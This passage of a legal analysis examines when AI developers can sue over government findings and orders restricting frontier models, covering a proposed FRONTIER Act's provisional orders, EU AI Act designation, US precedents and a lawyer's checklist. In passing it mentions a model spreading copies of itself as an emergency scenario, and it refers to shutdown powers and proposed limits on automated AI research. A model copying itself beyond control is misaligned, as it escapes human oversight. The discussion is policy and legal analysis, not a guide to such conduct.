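The Secretary can issue a provisional order on only a "preliminary determination", without first making the full finding. The order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it on the developer. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait.

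The following table shows the latest dates the bill allows if the Secretary serves the developer in the invented example with a provisional order on 1 June.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after service | 11 June |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after receiving the request | 11 July |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after service, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is earlier | 16 July |
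| Final order lapses unless renewed | 90 days after issue | 14 October |

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is still in force. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary must also decide the outcome first. A Secretary who had not ruled by 16 July could therefore no longer issue a final order, and could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

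A developer gains a little time by applying early. If it applied on 2 June, the Secretary would have to decide by 2 July and the provisional order would lapse by 9 July, a week sooner. If the developer also skipped the hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order from 12 June, and the developer could go to court sooner. But it would usually lose more than it gained, because at the hearing the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A developer that suspects the testers gave its model worked solutions would probably benefit more from seeing the test files than from saving a few weeks.

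The developer can also ask the Secretary to rescind the order. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, which is the quickest formal answer the bill provides.

Throughout this period the developer must obey the order. The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so 45 days of disobedience could cost up to $450 million. A person who wilfully violates an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. Section 8 covers any company that has trained a model above the bill's computing threshold, however little it earns. The bill classes a developer as "large" once its revenue reaches $50 million over three years, and for a company just above that line, the maximum 45-day penalty would be about nine times its revenue for that period. A very successful company might earn more than $10 million a day from the restricted model, so its executives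 would probably worry more about prison than about the fine.

Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days and can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Suing does not suspend the order. The order might well lapse before an appeal ended, but that would not necessarily end the case. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court heard a dispute over government contracts that were already complete, because two years was too short for courts to finish their review and the company could expect the same treatment again.

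### Orders that no court would review

Under the July text, a provisional order "shall not be deemed final agency action". Without that clause, the developer could plausibly argue from *Sackett* that the order is final, because it imposes immediate duties backed by penalties. The government would answer that the Secretary had not finished deciding. The bill settles that dispute in the government's favour. It also denies every court jurisdiction to review or suspend a provisional order "before a final order has been issued". After that, a court can consider the provisional order only as part of the case about the final one.

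If a final order follows, the developer has lost time but can still raise its objections. If the provisional order lapses on 16 July without a final order, the developer has no ordinary way to get a court to rule that the Secretary was wrong. It might have spent six weeks without its best model and lost customers to a competitor, and Section 8 provides no compensation for this. The Secretary would not have to publish the provisional order, although Congress would receive a copy within three days.

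An official could take advantage of this without acting in bad faith. The Secretary might serve a provisional order, negotiate for 40 days and lift it once the developer agreed to stronger security. Both sides might be satisfied, but no judge would have examined the evidence behind the order that forced the developer to negotiate. The restriction on repeated orders limits this tactic, since the Secretary would need materially different facts to issue another.

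The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act, violates the Constitution. Such claims resemble the one the Supreme Court allowed in *Axon*, where a company objected to the design of the agency prosecuting it. The exception is a much poorer fit for Anthropic's successful claims that officials had used their powers to punish it for its public statements. A developer making that argument under the FRONTIER Act would be objecting to a particular order, not to the section or the Secretary's authority, and the government would say that the developer had to wait to sue.

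Another clause helps developers by making section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground without following section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue over it. The bill does not require the restriction to be final before the developer sues. If a cabinet secretary used social media to order a company to withdraw a model because it was dangerous, the company could probably go to court immediately. But an official who relied on export policy, or gave no reason at all, might avoid the clause.

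This clause also creates an ambiguity. If the Secretary issues a provisional order without notice and fails to explain why notice was impossible, the developer could argue that the order is a restriction "not taken in accordance with this section" and sue at once. The government would probably win that argument, because the bar on reviewing provisional orders lists only the constitutional exception. A careful drafter would still specify which clause prevails.

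### The November revision

Trahan issued a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models but would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the bill.

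It isn't yet clear whether the revised text keeps the clauses on provisional orders, and a summary may be a poor guide. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, mentioned the agency hearing, the court in Washington and the right of appeal, but left out the bar on reviewing provisional orders. A developer's lawyer would therefore need to check the judicial review subsection of the revised text before relying on anything in the July timetable.

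### Chemicals, waste sites and pesticides

Congress has already had to decide when companies can dispute official findings of danger, and it has chosen differently for different hazards.

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires the EPA to evaluate whether certain chemicals present an unreasonable risk. Under 15 U.S.C. 2605(i), a finding of no unreasonable risk is final at once, so a court can review it then. A finding of unreasonable risk becomes final only when the EPA adopts a rule restricting the chemical, and a court then reviews the finding and the rule together.

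Treating the two findings differently makes sense. No rule follows a no-risk finding, so an environmental group that had to wait for a rule could never challenge the finding. A manufacturer that objects to a risk finding can sue once the EPA adopts a rule, which the agency must normally do within two years, though it can extend its deadlines by up to two more. The wait can still be long. The EPA completed its evaluation of chrysotile asbestos in December 2020 and did not announce the resulting ban until March 2024.

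If Congress copied this arrangement for AI, a competitor or campaign group with standing could immediately challenge a finding that a model was below the threshold. The developer of a model found to be above the threshold would have to wait for the restriction before suing. That wait would be tolerable if the statute required the Secretary to decide on a restriction by a fixed date. The invented example has no such date in the version where the finding permits a later order, so the developer could be left with a damaging finding that it could never challenge in court.

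CERCLA, the federal statute on cleaning up hazardous waste sites, is harsher. The EPA can order a company to clean up a site, and section 113(h) bars federal courts from reviewing the order until one of a few later events. The most important are a government suit to enforce the order or recover costs, and the company's own claim for reimbursement after it has finished the work. Congress wanted polluted sites cleaned up before disputes over them went to court. A company that refuses to comply without sufficient cause risks daily penalties and damages of up to three times what the government spent on the clean-up.

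This precedent would help a drafter who wanted to delay AI lawsuits. However, a company that obeys a CERCLA order can later try to recover its costs by showing that it was not liable or that the order was arbitrary. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give no similar claim to a developer that obeyed a provisional order which then lapsed.

Pesticide law shows that Congress can allow early review even in an emergency. The EPA can suspend a pesticide's registration before holding a hearing. Under 7 U.S.C. 136d(c)(4), the manufacturer can immediately ask a district court to review whether the suspension was arbitrary or procedurally improper. If the manufacturer wins, the court can only put the suspension on hold until the agency makes its final decision.

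The EPA used this power in February 1979 against the herbicide 2,4,5-T, after a study linked spraying in Oregon to miscarriages. Dow Chemical sued and had a ruling in about six weeks. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum*, a federal judge in Michigan declined in April to block the suspension, although he indicated that he would not have ordered it himself on the same evidence. The case weakens the claim that early review and emergency action are incompatible, though other judges might be less restrained.

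### Designation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has no special clause delaying lawsuits over systemic-risk designations. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can submit evidence that its model is an exception and does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can reject that evidence, and it can designate a model that the developer never reported.

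In American terms, designation is a finding that triggers duties. The developer of a designated model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the designation under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The test for whether a measure can be challenged resembles *Bennett*. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice held that a company can challenge a measure if it has binding legal effects that distinctly change the company's legal position. The court refused to hear IBM's challenge to a statement of objections, the document in which the Commission sets out its suspicions in a competition case. Its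 reasons were much the same as those that had defeated Standard Oil's suit against the FTC the year before. A designation should pass this test, but an alert from the scientific panel should not, because the Commission is free to reject it.

The developer has two months to sue, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. If it misses the deadline, it usually cannot contest the designation later. Suing does not automatically suspend the designation, but the court can order a suspension. After six months, the developer can also ask the Commission to reassess the model if it has new reasons.

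A case under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, suggests how this might go. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a "gatekeeper", which subjected it to a list of competition duties. ByteDance sued that November. In February 2024 the court's president refused to suspend the designation, and in July the court dismissed the case. ByteDance got a ruling on its objections within about eight months without first having to risk a fine, but it had to comply in the meantime.

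### Licences, safety standards and shutdown orders

Other American proposals would change which official act a developer has to challenge. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. A developer could easily challenge a refusal in court unless Congress said otherwise, because the APA lists the denial of a licence as agency action and the developer could not lawfully release the model without approval.

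Delay would be harder to challenge. If officials neither approved nor refused the model, the developer would have to ask a court to order a decision. The APA allows this when an agency has unreasonably delayed, but judges tend to give agencies a lot of time. A dispute might also arise before the developer applied, if an official told it that its model was advanced enough to need approval. That statement would resemble the wetlands determination in *Hawkes*, especially if the opposite answer would have protected the developer from penalties.

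The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the most directly relevant to automated AI research. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

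If CAISI imposed such a limit on a named company because its model had crossed a research-automation threshold, the company would have a new legal duty and a strong argument under *Sackett* for immediate review. An evaluator's internal report that the model was close to the threshold would be much harder to challenge. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, so the rules for reviewing those orders would matter long before the other measures took effect.

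A July 2026 bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power to order shutdowns. A shutdown order is a restriction, so a developer could ordinarily challenge it at once, together with any finding behind it, unless the statute postponed review. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block models. The next day, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described another planned bill and reported finding no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate proposals it covered.

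Under Anthropic's draft legislation of October 2026, the Commerce Department would instead ask a court to act. The developer could then dispute the finding before a judge restricted anything. It would have little reason to sue first, and if it did, a court would probably tell it to raise its objections in the government's case.

Going to court first need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and in a real emergency they can do so without hearing from the other side. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days before the judge has to extend it or hold a hearing, while a provisional order under the July FRONTIER Act can last up to 45 days. Going to court first would be less suitable if the evidence were highly classified, or if a model were already spreading copies of itself and even a few hours' delay mattered.

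### Early review or late review

One argument for early review is that the finding may be wrong. Capability tests are new, and testers can contaminate them, as the developer in the invented example alleges. An office that expects a judge to read its reasons within weeks has good reason to check its test files first. If review comes only after a long restriction, the developer may win after its model is no longer competitive.

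Late review also gives officials bargaining power. A company facing a daily penalty may accept almost any condition to get an order lifted, including ones that have little to do with the danger. This concern has a basis in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials set a deadline, threatened a designation and kept negotiating after signing it.

On the other hand, a mistaken judge could do more damage than a mistaken official. If a court wrongly suspended an order and someone then stole the model's weights, nobody could recall the copies. If a pause would cost the developer $200 million and an incident would cause $1 billion in damage, the pause is worth the cost only if it lowers the chance of the incident by at least 20 percentage points. If the damage would be $100 billion, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points is enough. People who think the worst incidents would be extremely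 damaging therefore have good reason to accept many unnecessary pauses, and to distrust a process in which the government must persuade a judge first.

That argument supports keeping the order in force during the lawsuit more than it supports preventing the lawsuit. Harlan gave the same answer to a similar worry in *Abbott*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suit against a final order doesn't automatically suspend it, and Congress could apply the same rule to provisional orders. It could also follow the pesticide statute and limit the judge to deciding whether the order was arbitrary. Officials would still have to spend time defending the case, which is a real burden for a small office in the middle of an emergency, but a modest one compared with a six-week suspension.

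A statute's rule on when developers may sue will affect how often agencies make formal findings. If a developer can sue as soon as an agency signs a finding, officials may prefer to phone the company and ask it to hold the model back. A request like the one OpenAI reported over GPT-5.6 leaves a court with very little to review. The public also learns less from a private call than from a written finding with reasons.

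Late review creates the opposite temptation, because officials who know that no court can examine a provisional order may issue one on weak evidence or when a request would have been enough. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this through its exclusivity clause, its limit on repeated orders and its reports to Congress, but none of these would give a developer a ruling on a provisional order that had lapsed.

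On balance, if a finding imposes duties immediately, the developer should probably be able to challenge it in court early, but the challenge should not automatically suspend it. The case for waiting is stronger when the finding imposes nothing yet and the statute sets a firm date for the next decision.

### How far Congress can delay review

The Constitution gives Congress wide freedom to decide when and where a company can sue. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), a mining company in Wyoming objected to a rule requiring it to post the names of two union officials as its workers' safety representatives, although its workers had no union. It sued before the government had issued any citation. The Supreme Court held that the company had to use the procedure in the mine safety statute, under which a company challenges a citation before an independent commission and then in a court of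 appeals.

The company said that it had to choose between obeying an unlawful rule and incurring daily fines. The Court accepted that the fines might become onerous, but noted that they were payable only after the commission and the court of appeals had finished their review. It left open the possibility of a different result if obeying were burdensome enough, and the penalties severe enough, to create a "constitutionally intolerable choice".

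That idea goes back to *Ex parte Young* (1908), which is better known for allowing suits against state officials who enforce unconstitutional laws. Minnesota had cut railway fares and freight rates, and a railway employee who charged the old passenger fare risked a $5,000 fine and five years in prison. The Supreme Court held that penalties heavy enough to deter a company from challenging a law in court have the same effect as barring the challenge. A developer served with a provisional order would cite this case first, because it would face penalties of $10 million a day and its managers could face prison.

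The government would rely on *General Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2010), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld CERCLA's system of clean-up orders. General Electric argued that the penalties effectively forced companies to obey without a hearing. The court answered that a company could refuse and make the EPA sue. A judge would then decide whether the order was proper, and could impose a penalty only if the company had wilfully disobeyed without sufficient cause. General Electric also argued that an order hurt its share price, brand and borrowing costs. The court held that these injuries came from the market's reaction and did not entitle the company to an earlier hearing.

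The reasoning in *General Electric* fits the FRONTIER Act only in part. As under CERCLA, the Attorney General would have to go to court to collect a penalty. But the July text bars the court in the penalty case from re-examining a final order, which the developer can challenge in a separate suit. The developer has no separate suit against a provisional order that has lapsed. If the Attorney General sought $450 million for disobedience of such an order, the text appears to leave no court able to decide whether the Secretary had grounds to issue it. The bill looks most vulnerable here, because the reasoning in *General Electric* depended on a judge examining the order before anyone paid.

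The possible prison sentence makes the problem worse. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use a deportation order to prove that a man had committed the crime of returning after deportation if defects in the original hearing had effectively denied him judicial review. A developer's executive charged with wilfully violating a lapsed provisional order would make a similar argument.

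A developer that obeyed the order would have a weaker constitutional case. The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act before a hearing when public safety is at stake. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), it upheld a federal power to shut dangerous mining operations immediately, noting that the operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards and then go to court. The mining statute required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. The FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for the hearing decision, which is slower but probably still acceptable if a court can review the final order soon afterwards.

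If no final order follows, Congress can generally bar courts from reviewing a claim that the Secretary misread the evidence, but it is much less clear that Congress can bar review of a claim that the Secretary issued the order to punish the developer's speech. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a former CIA employee claimed that the agency had dismissed him because he was gay. The Supreme Court held that a statute giving the agency's director broad power to dismiss staff did not block his constitutional claims, because Congress must say clearly when it means to bar review of such claims. The FRONTIER Act bars review much more clearly than that statute did, so a judge might have to decide whether Congress has the power to bar review of constitutional claims.

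The developer could raise some of these objections immediately. The bill exempts from the bar any claim that section 8 itself violates the Constitution, which includes a claim that the section leaves the developer with an intolerable choice. The developer could file that claim on the day it received the provisional order and ask the judge to suspend the order while deciding it. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by letting a developer contest a lapsed provisional order whenever the government sought a penalty for disobeying it.

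## Suing at once or waiting for sanctions

A developer that could sue over a capability threshold finding at once may still prefer to wait, because the government might never seek a penalty and a lawsuit could damage goodwill the developer needs from officials. But a developer that waits can lose the right to raise its objections or accumulate penalties, and one that sues too soon can lose for reasons unrelated to the finding's accuracy. The better choice depends on the deadline for suing, what a judge may consider in a later penalty case, and whether the developer complies in the meantime.

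### How long the developer has

Congress gives people six years to sue the federal government unless another statute sets a different deadline. The period starts when the claim "first accrues". At least six federal appeals courts used to count from the date the agency's action became final. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024).

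Corner Post is a truck stop in North Dakota that opened in 2018. It owed a fee to the customer's bank on every debit card sale. A 2011 regulation capped the fee at 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the sale, which Corner Post considered higher than Congress allowed. It joined a lawsuit in 2021, but the lower courts held that its time to sue had run out in 2017, before it opened. Justice Barrett wrote for the Supreme Court majority that an APA claim accrues only when final action injures the particular plaintiff, because that plaintiff cannot sue any earlier. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that agencies would now face lawsuits over old decisions forever.

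*Corner Post* changes little for a developer named in a finding that triggers duties. Barrett noted that a party subject to an order is injured when the order becomes final. The six years to sue would therefore run from 1 March, and the model would be obsolete long before they ended. The ruling matters more for a regulation that sets the threshold, because a company founded ten years later could still challenge it. That company might be too late, however, to claim that the office had skipped public comment. Courts have generally counted the six years for such procedural claims from the date of the agency's action, and the Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court left open when the period starts for those claims.

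The start of the six-year period is less certain for a finding that permits a later order. In a footnote, Barrett noted that an agency's action can be final before anyone has a ripe claim, and cited the cosmetics inspection case as an example. The developer could argue that its six years began only with the Secretary's order, but its lawyers should still count from the letter.

Special review statutes allow much less time. The Hobbs Act, which covers certain orders of the Federal Communications Commission and several other agencies, gives people 60 days from the entry of an order to seek review. Some challenges under the Clean Water Act must begin within 120 days. In *Corner Post* the Court distinguished periods like the Hobbs Act's from the six-year limit because they start when the agency acts, even if the plaintiff has not yet been harmed. If an AI statute allowed 60 days, the developer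 in the invented example would have to sue over the 1 March letter by 30 April. A developer that spent those weeks negotiating with the office could unknowingly lose its right to sue.

### When a developer that waits loses its objections

Suppose the developer misses the 30 April deadline and changes nothing, and the government sues for penalties in August. How Congress wrote the review statute determines whether the developer can then defend itself by arguing that the finding was wrong.

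The harshest precedent for a party that waits is *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Albert Yakus was convicted in Massachusetts of selling beef above the wartime maximum price. The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 gave sellers 60 days to protest a price regulation to the official in charge, after which they could go to a special court. Yakus had done neither. The Supreme Court held that he could not defend himself by attacking the regulation, because Congress had given him an earlier chance to do so and had barred every other court from considering its validity. Justice Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress could not direct a court to convict someone while forbidding it to consider whether the rule was valid.

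The Court took up the problem again in two disputes about junk faxes. In *PDR Network v. Carlton & Harris Chiropractic* (2019), a company that had faxed an offer of a free reference book wanted to dispute the FCC's view that such offers counted as advertisements. It had not challenged the FCC's order within the 60 days allowed by the Hobbs Act. The Court said that whether the company could still dispute the FCC's view was "difficult to answer" and sent the case back with two other questions. These were whether the order had the force of law or only gave the FCC's interpretation, and whether the company had had a "prior" and "adequate" opportunity to challenge it, a condition in section 703 of the APA. A developer that did not exist when an office published its threshold could argue that it had no such opportunity.

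Six years later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court answered the question it had avoided. McLaughlin had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unsolicited faxes, on behalf of a group that included people who received them through online services. During the case, the FCC told an unrelated company that the statute covered only traditional fax machines. Nobody challenged that ruling within 60 days, and the trial judge, who felt bound by it, removed the online recipients from the case. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three.

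In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), Justice Kavanaugh divided review statutes into three groups, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case. Some expressly bar a court from reviewing the agency's action in a later enforcement case, some expressly allow it, and some do not mention it. Under statutes in the third group, the court in the enforcement case must interpret the law for itself, giving the agency's reading "appropriate respect". Kavanaugh placed the Hobbs Act in this group and distinguished *Yakus* because the price control statute there had expressly stopped other courts from considering a regulation's validity. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the Hobbs Act reserves the power to "determine the validity" of FCC orders to the appeals courts, and that a trial judge who rejects the FCC's reading is determining an order's validity.

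*McLaughlin* would help a developer that had missed a deadline and wanted to argue that the office had misread the words "without human assistance". It is less certain to help with the worked solutions, because the disagreement in that case was about a statute's meaning, not about evidence. The developer could rely on section 703, which generally allows review in enforcement cases. The government would answer that the developer had an adequate chance to object in March and April.

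The wording that triggers the duties also matters. If they apply to any model that "has crossed the threshold", the government has to prove in the penalty case that this model did, and the developer can dispute the test without challenging the finding. If they apply to a model that "the office has found" to have crossed it, the developer cannot escape them unless a court sets the finding aside. The second wording makes it easier to sue early, as *Sackett* suggests, but also makes waiting for sanctions riskier.

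The FRONTIER Act belongs in Kavanaugh's first group because the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives bars a court hearing a penalty suit from re-examining a final order. Once the Attorney General showed a violation, the court would also have to order the developer to comply, even without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

The bill sets no deadline for the developer's own suit against a final order, so the six-year limit would presumably apply. A developer facing a penalty claim could file that suit late, in the same Washington court, and ask the judge to decide it first, but the bill doesn't require the judge to agree. It is also unclear whether penalties for past disobedience would survive if the court later set the order aside, since the order remains "effective and enforceable" until then.

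Executives facing prosecution might have slightly more scope to challenge the finding. The Clean Water Act rules out review "in any civil or criminal proceeding for enforcement" (quoted in Weil's *Supreme Court Holds That the Hobbs Act Does Not Bar District Courts*, 2025), while the FRONTIER Act refers only to "an action" under its enforcement subsection. That subsection contains the criminal penalty, but a defendant could argue that "action" normally means a civil case and that Congress must be clearer before it takes away a defence to a charge that can lead to prison.

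### The protective suit

A developer often cannot tell within 60 days whether a letter is final. If it waits because it thinks the letter is not final, and a judge later disagrees, it will have missed the deadline. Lawyers deal with this by filing a protective suit. The developer sues within the deadline, tells the court that the finding may not be final, and asks the judge to pause the case until the agency takes its next step.

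In *Eagle-Picher Industries v. EPA* (1985), the D.C. Circuit warned companies that if they had any doubt about whether a claim was ripe, they had to file it on time or risk losing it. Anthropic's second petition against its exclusion under the 2018 procurement statute looks like a precaution against that risk.

If the judge refuses to pause the case and dismisses it, the dismissal can still help the developer. If the government wins the dismissal by arguing that the finding was not final, it will have great difficulty arguing later that the deadline to sue ran from the date of that finding. The developer should keep a copy of the government's brief and file again as soon as the next decision arrives. Because of the incurable prematurity rule, the developer should not ask the agency to reconsider in the meantime.

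A protective suit is rarely worth the trouble under the ordinary six-year limit, because the developer can wait a few months for the agency to act and still have years left to sue.

### What can go wrong with an early suit

A developer whose suit is dismissed for lack of finality or ripeness can normally sue again, so it mainly loses time and legal fees. Losing on the merits is worse, because if a judge upholds the test in the developer's own suit, the developer usually cannot reopen the same question when the government seeks a penalty. A company with weak evidence in March might therefore do better to spend a month analysing the test files before it sues, if the deadline allows.

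In an early suit, the judge may also have little to review beyond the official record. If the developer ran its own tests after the director signed the finding, the judge may not consider the results. Gaps in the office's record can help the developer, because government lawyers generally cannot fill them with reasons the office never gave. But the judge may send the finding back for a better explanation while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai's listing.

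Filing a suit does not suspend the finding, but section 705 of the APA lets a court postpone the effect of an agency's action while it hears the case. The developer has to ask for this separately. Judges usually consider how likely the developer is to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and how postponement would affect the government and the public. Courts do not normally treat lost money as irreparable, because a winning party can usually recover it. However, the Congressional Research Service explains that the APA does not authorise money damages against the government, so a developer can argue that it would never recover its losses. In *Thunder Basin*, Justice Scalia made much the same point about the cost of obeying a rule that a court later finds invalid. Courts differ over how large such a loss must be to count as irreparable.

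The developer should ask for an order that specifically stops penalties from accruing. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court did not settle whether a temporary injunction protects a company from later punishment for what it did while the injunction was in force. Justice Stevens thought it did not necessarily do so, while Justice Marshall thought it normally should.

Two older cases show how much a prompt challenge can matter. In *Wadley Southern Railway v. Georgia* (1915), a railway ignored a state commission's order without challenging it in court, and the Supreme Court upheld a $1,000 penalty. In *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), a laundry did sue over an order setting its prices. The Court held that even if the laundry lost, it should not have to pay penalties that built up during the case, provided it had reasonable grounds for its challenge. A developer that sues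 promptly would cite *Love*. But the laundry could get the order reviewed only by breaking it, while a developer with a right to sue under the APA could obey and sue at the same time. *Love* may therefore protect the developer less than it protected the laundry.

### When the model or the order is gone

A court cannot decide a dispute once its ruling would make no practical difference. The case is then moot, even if it was valid when the developer filed it. AI cases are unusually prone to this. In the invented example, the developer might replace its model in July and delete the old weights, which would end its duties to protect them. A final order under the FRONTIER Act might also lapse before the court ruled.

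A case stays live while a penalty is unpaid, because the ruling would affect whether the developer owes the money. It also stays live while the order has a continuing legal effect. Unless it provides otherwise, a FRONTIER Act order restricting a model also covers any model made by changing that model's weights and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer that released such a model would still be bound by the order, so its case would still be live.

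Once the developer has sued, the government cannot easily end the case by withdrawing the finding. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials took a man off the No Fly List during his lawsuit and declared that they would not relist him based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue, because the declaration did not rule out relisting him later for doing the same things. An office that withdrew its finding "pending further tests" would have the same difficulty.

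If a court would otherwise dismiss the case as moot, the developer may be able to use an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The phrase comes from *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1911), where an order about a wharf in Galveston had expired after two years. The developer must show that this kind of government action ends too quickly for a court to finish reviewing it, and that the developer can reasonably expect to face the same action again.

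A 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act should easily meet the first requirement, since even two years was too short in *Kingdomware*. Whether it meets the second depends on the objection. If the office thinks that restarting a crashed model is not "human assistance", it will probably apply that reading to the developer's next model too. The worked solutions, by contrast, may have been one tester's mistake that the office has since corrected. A developer therefore has a better chance of keeping its case alive if it pleads the recurring legal error as well as the tester's mistake, and gives the court evidence of when its next model is due.

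### A 240-day lawsuit

In the version of the invented example where the finding triggers duties, suppose the developer sues on 1 March and the court rules 240 days later, on 27 October. Obeying the statute costs $20 million upfront to better secure the model's weights, then $100,000 a day for reporting and slower research. Disobeying it risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. These assumed figures leave out legal fees. A winning developer is also assumed to owe no penalty, though that depends on the statute.

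| Choice | Cost if the developer wins | Greatest cost if it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Obey and sue | $44 million | $44 million |
| Disobey and sue | Nothing | $260 million |
| Disobey and wait for a penalty suit | Nothing | $500 million if the government sues on day 240 and its case also takes 240 days |

A developer that obeys spends $20 million on security and $24 million over the 240 days. It cannot recover this money from the government if it wins, though it keeps the better security. A developer that disobeys while it sues could owe $240 million in penalties if it loses, and would still have to spend the $20 million on security.

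On these figures, disobeying while suing is cheaper on average only if the developer's chance of losing is below 17 per cent, because 17 per cent of $260 million is about $44 million. Few lawyers would promise a client such good odds against a technical agency. But the result depends heavily on the likely penalty. If the court would impose only a quarter of the maximum, the cost of losing falls to $80 million, and disobeying is cheaper on average if the chance of losing is below 55 per cent. A company that has seen regulators settle for small sums may therefore be tempted to disobey.

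If a developer disobeys and waits, the government may never sue. But the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and it decides when to start. Even if there were only a one in four chance that it would sue, and an even chance that it would then win, the average cost in the table's last row would be $62.5 million, which is more than the cost of obeying. By the time the government sued, the developer might also have lost the right to raise some of its objections. A developer that obeys and waits will never face a penalty suit, so it will never get a ruling unless it sues.

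A successful request for postponement improves the first two choices. If the court suspended the finding after 30 days, the developer that obeyed would have spent $23 million, and the one that disobeyed would have risked $30 million in penalties instead of $240 million.

The table also leaves out the purpose of the duties. If the office is right about the model, a developer that disobeys for 240 days makes it easier for someone to steal the weights of a system that can automate AI research. Disobedience may also turn an honest disagreement into a wilful violation, and gives the judge a reason to doubt the developer's good faith when it asks for a postponement. In most cases the developer should obey, sue and ask for a postponement on the first day. The strongest exception is a duty that would cause the harm the developer is suing to prevent, such as a duty to publish a trade secret. The developer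 can then obey the other duties and ask the court for an emergency order on that one.

### A checklist for the developer's lawyer

1. Identify who made the finding and under which power. The usual mistake is to assume that the APA covers every official statement, including the President's decisions, a private evaluator's report and export control decisions.
2. Look in the statute for a special court, a deadline and any bar on review. Lawyers go wrong here by relying on the six-year limit when Congress has allowed only 60 days.
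3. Check whether an official with the power to decide has finished deciding. It is easy to mistake a firmly worded staff letter for the agency's final position.
4. Compare the developer's legal rights and duties on the day before the finding with those on the day after. Cancelled contracts do not satisfy this test, however large they are.
5. Ask whether another court procedure is adequate. A chance to defend against penalties that grow every day usually is not, but many developers overlook a statutory right of appeal that would be.
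6. Separate the objections that a judge can decide now from those that depend on a future order. A complaint that mixes them invites the judge to dismiss both.
7. Find out which objections the developer could still raise in a penalty case. The common error is to read *McLaughlin* as protecting every late objection, even where Congress has expressly barred review. If the deadline is short and finality is in doubt, file a protective suit.
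8. Decide whether to obey, and ask the court to postpone the finding. Executives often believe that filing the suit stops the penalties.
9. Plan for the model's replacement or the order's expiry. Developers tend to collect evidence of continuing harm only after the government has argued that the case is moot.
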